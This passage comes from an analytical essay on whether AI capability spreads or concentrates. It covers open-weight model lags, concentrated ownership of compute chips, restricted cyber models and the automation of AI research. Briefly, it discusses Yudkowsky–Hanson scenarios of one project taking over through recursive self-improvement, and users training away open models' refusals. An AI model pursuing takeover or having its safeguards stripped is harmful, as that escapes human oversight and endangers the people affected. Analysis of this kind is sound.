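In a separate article, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag equals five points. But the average gap that Epoch measured directly was eight points, with a likely range of seven to 11. Eight points equals a lag of 6.4 months, which is much closer to the stricter estimate. The four-month figure resolves uncertain scores in favor of open models, so "four to six months" is a fairer summary.

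A lag of the same length also matters more than it used to. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about eight points a year, so a model four months behind trailed by less than three points. A model four months behind now trails by five points.

Average lags hide large swings between releases. For the table below, the lag is the time from the first model that scored higher to the release of the open-weight model, using Epoch's September data:

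| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | First model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 days |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days |

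Because the scores are uncertain, differences of a few weeks in this table don't mean much. But open-weight models were closer to the frontier in July 2024 and January 2025 than at any later release, contrary to the common view that the gap has steadily closed. The lag also grows until the next strong open release. Kimi K3 was 133 days behind when it came out and 180 by 1 September.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that a single fixed set of tests gives a misleading history when models are compared over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. For example, open and closed models may both score close to 100 per cent on an old test, so the gap between them seems to vanish. Epoch's index reduces this problem by combining tests of different difficulty, but can't remove it.

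Open-weight developers may also tune their models more heavily for public tests. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse relative to closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, and accepts that its estimate may be too low for that reason.

Government testers have found lags of a similar length. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. If tuning for public tests explained most of the open models' success, these lags should have been much longer than Epoch's.

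CAISI also reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's. Staying six months behind the frontier evidently takes far less revenue than leading it, although Z.ai can also raise money from investors, who valued it at $65 billion in July 2026.

Open-weight developers were still releasing competitive models late in 2026. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral those of Large 4, and that the Moonshot model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. That result doesn't show that the two models are equal overall, because the test covers one specialised field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, makes a broader comparison and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days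 behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Companies now do a lot of work with these models. Cloutier and colleagues dismiss the excitement over R1 in early 2025 because, they say, nobody used it for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues say this is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may well have grown by August.

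### What a download leaves out

Having a model's weights isn't enough to repeat its training or find out exactly what it learned from. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland has released a model's weights, data and training code together.

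The missing data and methods matter most for the next generation of models. A company can build a good product on Kimi K3 without being able to train K3's successor. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, that company would still have K3, but at 15 points a year it would fall another 7.5 points behind in six months, about as much as the average gap in early 2026.

The supply of open weights depends on the decisions of a few companies, and those decisions change. Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open-weight models in 2024, but Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, its main release of April 2026. Alibaba has released many open models, but TecAdmin lists its Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, as available only through an API. Governments could also cut off the supply. Mozilla notes that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against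 it.

A download also comes without the services that a developer runs around its own model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and users can train away the model's own refusals. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking skill is so important because nobody can withdraw a dangerous ability once it reaches open weights.

### Restricted and unreleased models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners in Project Glasswing were using it to find and fix flaws before any public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mythos may have found them, though the timing doesn't prove it. If it did, the organisations with early access got a head start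 of weeks or months on everyone else.

Anthropic has since made such restrictions part of its normal product range. In November 2026, it released two versions of the same model at the same price. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has verified. TecAdmin reports that business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a security product. Two companies with the same budget can therefore get quite different abilities, depending on whether Anthropic approves them.

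This kind of restriction delays diffusion but probably doesn't prevent it. If AISI's estimate of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its hacking skill between August and November 2026. They may have needed longer, because outsiders can't train on a restricted model's answers. That rules out distillation, one of the cheapest ways to catch up, at least until a comparable model goes on general sale.

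Public rankings can miss restricted models. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results, and it has no score for Mythos Preview. Epoch warns that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons.

Measuring the lag from public releases understates it when a developer has already been using its model privately. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, so Anthropic had a very strong model for more than two months before most customers could use anything similar. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months, a rival four months behind the public release is seven months behind the developer's own staff. At 15 points a year, the gap is almost nine points instead of five.

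Large rivals also have unreleased models, so the real gap between OpenAI and Google, for example, could be larger or smaller than the gap between their public scores. People who rely on downloads can use only released models, so they are at least as far behind the best existing model as the public figures show.

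## Did control of computing power spread as well?

Control of computing power became more concentrated while capability spread. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other developers can still build strong models on rented chips, but they depend on the owners for price and supply.

### How much hardware would AI need?

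Yudkowsky expected AI progress to come mostly from better algorithms. In the debate with Hanson, he roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and thought one from 1996 might be enough. He argued partly from evolution. Human brains are about four times as big as chimpanzee brains, but he thought better algorithms almost certainly explained most of the difference in ability. He couldn't rule out a large agency running its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but he found that case hard to analyse because he didn't expect it.

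Hanson wrote less about hardware but gave it more weight. He thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to apply old methods on a larger scale, and that new designs contributed little. He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

How widely control of computing power is spread affects how easily one project could take over. If better algorithms are enough, a program in a basement might improve enormously overnight without anyone noticing. If it also needs more hardware, buying, renting or stealing that hardware takes longer and is easier to see.

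*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson. Between 2012 and 2020 the compute used in AI training runs doubled about every six months, which the reviewer thought would have astonished anyone who believed Yudkowsky. Even a start-up trying to be frugal in 2023 needed a machine that would easily have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. The reviewer still thought algorithms and data were probably the bigger obstacle for organisations such as OpenAI and Google that already had huge amounts of compute. Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy use of compute to the limits of human researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but it would not have helped anyone predict what developers would buy.

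Hanson was right about the importance of hardware, but falling prices explain only a small part of the growth in computing power that followed. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over about 15 years, while spending on it grew 3.09-fold. The ratio of the two, 1.33, is the yearly gain in compute per dollar from cheaper chips. Over ten years at those rates, cheaper chips would multiply compute by about 17 and bigger budgets would multiply it by about 80,000. Although anyone can buy cheaper chips, very few organisations can triple their budget every year.

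None of the many-actor scenarios included concentrated ownership of computing hardware. Drexler came closest to anticipating it. He correctly expected that competing in AI would require large-scale computing, but he did not forecast who would own the computers. Bostrom expected capital to earn all the income, which makes ownership very important, but his argument does not depend on how many owners the machines have. Hanson's em economy depends on competing sellers of computing power, because a company that owned most of the computers could charge far more than they cost to run.

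### Five companies own most of the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's seventh-generation TPU, a chip Google designs for its own data centres. It can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

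By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about five million, a quarter of the total. The other four large owners are Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and these five companies run the largest networks of data centres. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any of the leading American owners.

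Epoch AI estimates these figures from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, since chips with the same rating can perform differently on real work. But Epoch used the same method for the whole period, so the rise from 63 to 71 per cent is probably not just measurement error.

No single site holds much of the total AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000. Each figure is less than 3 per cent of all the chips sold. Colossus 2 has since grown, and in September 2026 Epoch AI ranked it as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts.

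### What the owners are spending

Companies report what they spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips as capital expenditure, or capex. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion of planned capex for 2026 at Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results, up 77 per cent on 2025. Six months later the total had hardly changed, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*:

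| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money is spent on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about two-thirds of the company's capex in the third quarter, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Even so, the four owners plan to invest far more than AI developers can spend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about 7 per cent of the four owners' planned investment.

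The owners are now straining to pay for it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from a year earlier, and that only Microsoft's was positive in the latest quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. Investors' reaction to the third-quarter results cut the four companies' combined market value by $900 billion.

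Hyperscalers' spending may still rise next year. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report from LaC News24, cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for 2027. If investors refuse to fund that, the largest owners will have to slow down. That wouldn't necessarily help smaller companies, which usually find it harder to borrow when lenders are nervous.

### Nvidia's position

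Most of the owners buy from the same supplier, Nvidia. A Wells Fargo report that Korinek and Vipra cite put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs at 98 per cent in early 2024. That figure leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs, which are not GPUs.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives the company's gross margin as 74.8 per cent, which means it spent only about $25 on making the products for every $100 of sales. A supplier with strong competitors could hardly charge so much more than its products cost to make.

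Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of future supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory. A new chip company needs the same kind of memory and may have trouble getting it.

Nvidia's sales also provide some evidence of wider ownership. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the October quarter, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. Smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, an increase of 195 per cent. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of these sales fell from about 69 per cent to 56 per cent in a year. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the smaller cloud companies rent many of their chips to the largest companies, as CoreWeave does to OpenAI and Meta. But if the trend continues, the 71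 per cent figure for ownership could soon start to fall.

### Developers rent from their rivals

Most leading developers own few of the chips they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which it describes as more tentative than its usual data:

| Developer | Compute it used, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
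| Anthropic | One million or more | Amazon, Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's total | Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta, with some rented |

Together, these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and other systems, such as those that choose the advertisements and posts people see on social media. So the companies that own the most compute do not necessarily have the best models. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but may have used half or more of it to recommend content.

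Companies that rent out computing power often compete with the AI developers that rent it. Google sells its own Gemini models, but it also rents chips to Anthropic and has invested in it. Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was for a time its only cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that Microsoft was also developing rival models and could use its position to strangle OpenAI.

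OpenAI has since reduced that risk by also renting from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic went further, agreeing in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, another competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with five suppliers can withstand a dispute with one of them. It would still be in trouble if several ran short of chips at once, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

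The owners of the chips also have good reasons to keep renting them to AI developers. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and an owner that cut off a large developer would have to find another customer for hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers can therefore usually rely on keeping their access. They have less protection if an owner comes to believe that its own model could dominate the market, since it might then gain more by keeping the chips than by renting them out.

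### How many developers can a market support?

A simple economic model helps explain why so few companies stay at the very top. Suppose *n* companies sell the same product and compete by choosing how much of it to supply. Each must first pay a fixed cost *F* to develop a frontier model. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, each company earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before paying *F*, where *S* is the size of the market. Earnings fall with the square of *n* + 1 because a new competitor takes some customers and also lowers the price everyone gets.

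Companies enter until the next one could no longer cover its fixed cost. This gives

*n* ≈ √(*S*/*F*) − 1, rounded down to a whole number.

If the market is 25 times the fixed cost, four companies can survive. A fifth would reduce each company's earnings to 25/36 of *F*, so all five would lose money. The table shows what happens when the market or the cost grows:

| Change | *S*/*F* | Companies |
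|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 4 |
| Market and cost both grow tenfold | 25 | 4 |
| Only the market grows tenfold | 250 | 14 |
| Only the cost grows tenfold | 2.5 | 0 |

A bigger market therefore supports more developers only if it grows faster than the cost of competing in it. Because of the square root, the number of developers also rises slowly. The ratio has to go from 25 to 81 for the number to double from four to eight.

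In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why costs and market size often grow together. He compared industries in which companies pay a roughly fixed price to set up with industries in which they choose how much to spend on advertising or research. Where the set-up cost is fixed, a larger market attracts more companies, and each one's share shrinks. Where spending wins customers, companies in a larger market have reason to spend more, and those that can't keep up drop out. Such an industry may stay concentrated however large it becomes.

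Frontier AI belongs in Sutton's second group. No developer has to spend a particular amount on training, but more compute reliably produces a better AI system, so each has a reason to outspend the others. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue run rate more than tripled, close to the 3.09-fold yearly growth in training costs. If the whole market grew at that rate, the model would predict little change in the number of developers at the top. Only three companies have held first place since early 2023, which is encouraging but only loosely supports the prediction, because nobody has good figures for the whole market or the full cost of staying in it.

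The economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a similar view in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer could serve everyone more cheaply than several could, but they expected intense competition among less advanced models. At the time, OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4. By November 2024, when Vipra and Korinek published a revised version, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and the revision described the competition as fierce. They still thought rising costs were quickly reducing the number of developers that a market of a given size could support. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than costs.

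They also noticed a problem the simple model leaves out. In late 2024 developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models, which suggests they were competing on price rather than quantity. When products are identical, a price war continues until nobody can recover the cost of training, and in the long run only one company survives. There may therefore have been many developers in 2024 only because investors were willing to fund losses in the hope of later profits.

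Korinek and Vipra compared this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money until one or a few remained. Some AI companies have already stopped competing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, including its co-founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. But one of the strongest reasons the platforms became dominant is much weaker for AI companies, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people join.

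### Why capability still spreads

Once a developer publishes a method, any number of others can copy it for almost nothing and use it simultaneously. Only one developer can use a given chip at a time, so when Google buys a million chips, other companies have to rent them from Google or do without them. This difference is enough to make AI capability spread while ownership of chips becomes more concentrated.

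The entry model gives the same result for developers that don't try to reach the frontier. Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls as methods and chips improve. Suppose the market for models at last year's level is worth 25 times the cost of building one, and that this cost halves every year while the market stays the same size. The market can support four companies at first, six after one year, and nine after two.

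Renting also lets new companies enter before they have built any data centres, and a rich founder can build one quickly. xAI reached the top three on the popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough money could challenge the leaders. But xAI's founder was Elon Musk, one of the richest people in the world, so those challengers may all need very wealthy backers.

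Open weights spread capability further, but they don't remove the need for chips. Someone who downloads a very large model usually has to rent a server to run it, often from one of the five largest chip owners. All of these except Meta, which has no cloud business, offer open-weight models on their clouds. The cloud company can cut that user off even though the model's developer can't.

### Could ownership spread later?

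Cheaper training could reduce the advantage of owning so many chips. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Less than two years earlier, GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings because the company's figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips. But it still shows that a follower can train a strong model for a small fraction of what the leader paid.

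Smaller and more efficient models also let people do more on their own devices, but so far efficiency has not reduced demand for data centres. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent, and its use of compute kept growing about fourfold a year. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse model to fall to less than a tenth within a year, yet in October 2026 it raised the lower end of its spending plan by $5 billion. People ask for more answers when each one costs less, and agents use far more text than chatbots do.

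Other chip designers threaten Nvidia, but they do not yet threaten the largest owners of computing power. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in computing power to its TPUs, which make up almost four million of its five million H100-equivalents. Amazon also designs its own chips. Google's and Amazon's chips have weakened Nvidia's hold on the market by making two of its biggest customers less dependent on it.

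Ownership would spread more if Google sold TPUs instead of only renting them out. Anthropic planned to buy many in 2026, and Business Standard reports that sales to outside customers could reach $75 billion in 2027. That is still less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter, and the buyers would depend on Google, a competitor, for their next generation of chips.

A new large owner has also appeared. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Financial Times. If it follows through, it will spend more in 2027 than Amazon plans to spend in 2026. This would lower the share of the present five without making ownership much broader.

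China is the strongest evidence that a country can stay close to the frontier with little hardware. American export controls ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that Nvidia's latest forecast includes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the country's main source of new AI computing power, at least by rated speed. China's share of the world's AI computing power has still fallen, but three of the eight companies close to the frontier in September 2026 were Chinese.

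The ownership figures somewhat understate how much compute Chinese developers have. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, though that is only about half a per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Foreign data centres may matter more. American rules restrict chip sales but do not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and Epoch attributes rented chips to their owners rather than to the companies renting them.

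The American government could try to close that gap in the rules. The five largest owners and Nvidia are all American companies, which gives Washington more legal authority over AI hardware than any government has over published research or downloaded weights.

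## Do gains from automated AI research spread or stay with one developer?

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI agents for much of their research, and neither had gained a lasting lead from doing so. But people still direct the work, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if AI systems did the research by themselves. Methods may also stop spreading if the leading developers keep more of them private.

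### Why Hanson and Drexler expected dispersed gains

In Hanson's collective growth scenario, power would be dispersed because every project would buy or copy most of its improvements from others. A leader's advantage would be limited to the small share of improvements it had made itself and kept secret.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how efficiently AI systems learn and improve, points out that sharing methods and results also reduces how much work each contributor must repeat. Progress can therefore speed up even while each further improvement takes more effort.

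*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Yudkowsky had become less sure by 2011 that each project's improvements would stay within that project, because chess programs had benefited from shared techniques. He still kept his overall position. According to the review, AI work now builds on other AI work so easily that many people who worry about safety want all AI research to be secret.

Drexler expected task-focused tools, rather than a self-rewriting system, to automate AI research. Gains from such tools could spread because many groups can own similar ones, unless the best tools stay proprietary. With a self-rewriting system, the gains would stay within that system.

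*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. It calls the improvement recursive only if the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains. A rise in AI's share of research is not enough to show this.

### How much of the research do agents do?

Anthropic has published an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

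Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL5 requires the AI to identify a problem, decide what work is needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

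These figures are self-reported. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. If those models overrated AI's contribution, the index is too high. The index also measures who does the work, so it can't show how much AI speeds up development of the next model.

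OpenAI's evidence is self-reported too. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

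Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce found a similar dependence. Its agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. It also warns that the hours agents run do not measure useful work.

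An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace came later in the autumn from METR, which worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training, computing capacity and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but considered that share very uncertain.

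METR's estimate is only partly independent, because it relies on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's index of benchmark results. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Still, the estimate is much better evidence of acceleration than the opinions of Anthropic employees, some of whom thought in informal polls in October that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

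As Drexler expected, AI has so far sped up AI research in steps, through tools that people direct, and no system redesigns itself. But he expected the tools to be task-focused, whereas the same general models now write code, monitor experiments and answer technical questions.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model uses these variables:

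| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the training compute to reach the same ability |
| *C* | AI capability, here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| *T* | Compute for training |
| *L* | Human research labour |
| *E* | Compute for experiments |
| *K* | Compute for running AI systems that do research |
| *R* | Total research effort, which combines *L*, *E* and the AI researchers that run on *K* |

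Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute. The more capable model adds to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

*r* × *u* × *s* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, which is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R* during a period of steady progress. It already accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. The term *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability, and *s* converts a proportional improvement in algorithms into points of capability.

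The available estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues put *s* at about 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points. The condition then holds only if *u* exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 per cent a point since developers introduced coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff reported in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed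 by METR reported gains of 1.4 to two times, and even a twofold gain would be less than 5 per cent a point.

At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, then one of about 0.35 per cent, and so on. Including the original improvement, these shrinking gains would add up to more than 2 per cent. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal while the loop remains below the threshold, so METR's estimate of 1.9 times does not show that Anthropic has crossed it.

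The calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is less than the 9 per cent they estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The numbers are too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit from each extra point is probably rising.

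Bottlenecks could still end an acceleration soon after it starts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute that process needs to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even if AI cut it to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived accelerations "growth spurts". For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to start improving the other process as well.

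### When does a leader pull away?

The feedback condition also determines whether a rival can catch up when two developers share nothing. Suppose they have the same staff and compute, but the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by 0.5 per cent, the leader's efficiency grows only 71 per cent as fast as the rival's in percentage terms, so the rival catches up. If the same rise increases the flow by 1.5 per cent, the leader's efficiency grows 41 per cent faster than the rival's, and the leader pulls away.

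Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires secrecy, plus either a loop strong enough for a lead to grow or a leader with more resources.

In practice, rivals learn from one another after a delay. If a leader gains 15 points a year on Epoch's index, close to the recent pace, and every gain reaches its rival six months later, the gap between them is what the leader gained in the last six months, or 7.5 points. The gap stays constant as long as the pace and the delay don't change.

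The table extends this example, with both developers starting at the same level. In the last two cases, the leader permanently keeps a fifth of its gains private.

| Case | Gap after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gains 15 points every year | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The leader gains 15 points, then 30, then 60 | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| The leader accelerates in the same way, but the delay halves each year | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
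| The leader gains 15 points every year and keeps a fifth private | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| The leader does the same, but the rival adds three points a year from its own research | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A single increase in speed widens the gap only up to a limit. If the leader's pace rises by a factor of 1.9 and stays there, the gap grows from 7.5 points to about 14 and then stops growing. If the pace later returns to 15 points a year, the gap shrinks back to 7.5 points within six months. The gap keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating faster than the delay shrinks, or if it withholds more than the rival can discover for itself.

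The same gap in points may not always give a developer the same advantage in power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in what they can do in the world.

### Evidence that developers are automating together

Anthropic's agents first worked more hours than its people in March 2026, and the agents in OpenAI's research organisation reached the same point in about June. The companies may count hours differently, but a gap of about three months suggests that neither has a research method the other cannot reproduce. Their products were also close in performance at the time. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, places the top four companies' models within 25 points of each other in a ranking based on human votes. On a standard chess-style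 scale, a model with a 25-point lead would win only about 54 per cent of comparisons.

Other developers can also buy similar tools. The median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, which a well-funded rival can easily afford. The heaviest tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. Few universities could pay that much, so buying tools spreads automated research mainly to other rich companies.

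The need for human direction probably also limits how far the leading developer can get ahead. If agents spend most of their time waiting for people, a developer can't multiply its research output just by running more of them. People who learn to direct agents well can also take that skill to another company.

This evidence fits Hanson's view, although the group sharing the gains is much smaller than an economy.

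### Why the gains could stay private

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from METR's published report. Diario Popular reports that the company said the details could help other AI developers. If so, Anthropic's methods would work elsewhere, contrary to Yudkowsky's expectation that projects would be too different to use one another's improvements. But developers have a strong reason to hide methods that rivals could use, so improvements may not spread as Hanson expected, even if he is right that they are easy to transfer.

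Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now also the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest systems.

Automation could also reduce how much knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, because an agent's records stay on the developer's servers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Far fewer people in such a company would know how the research worked and be able to take that knowledge elsewhere.

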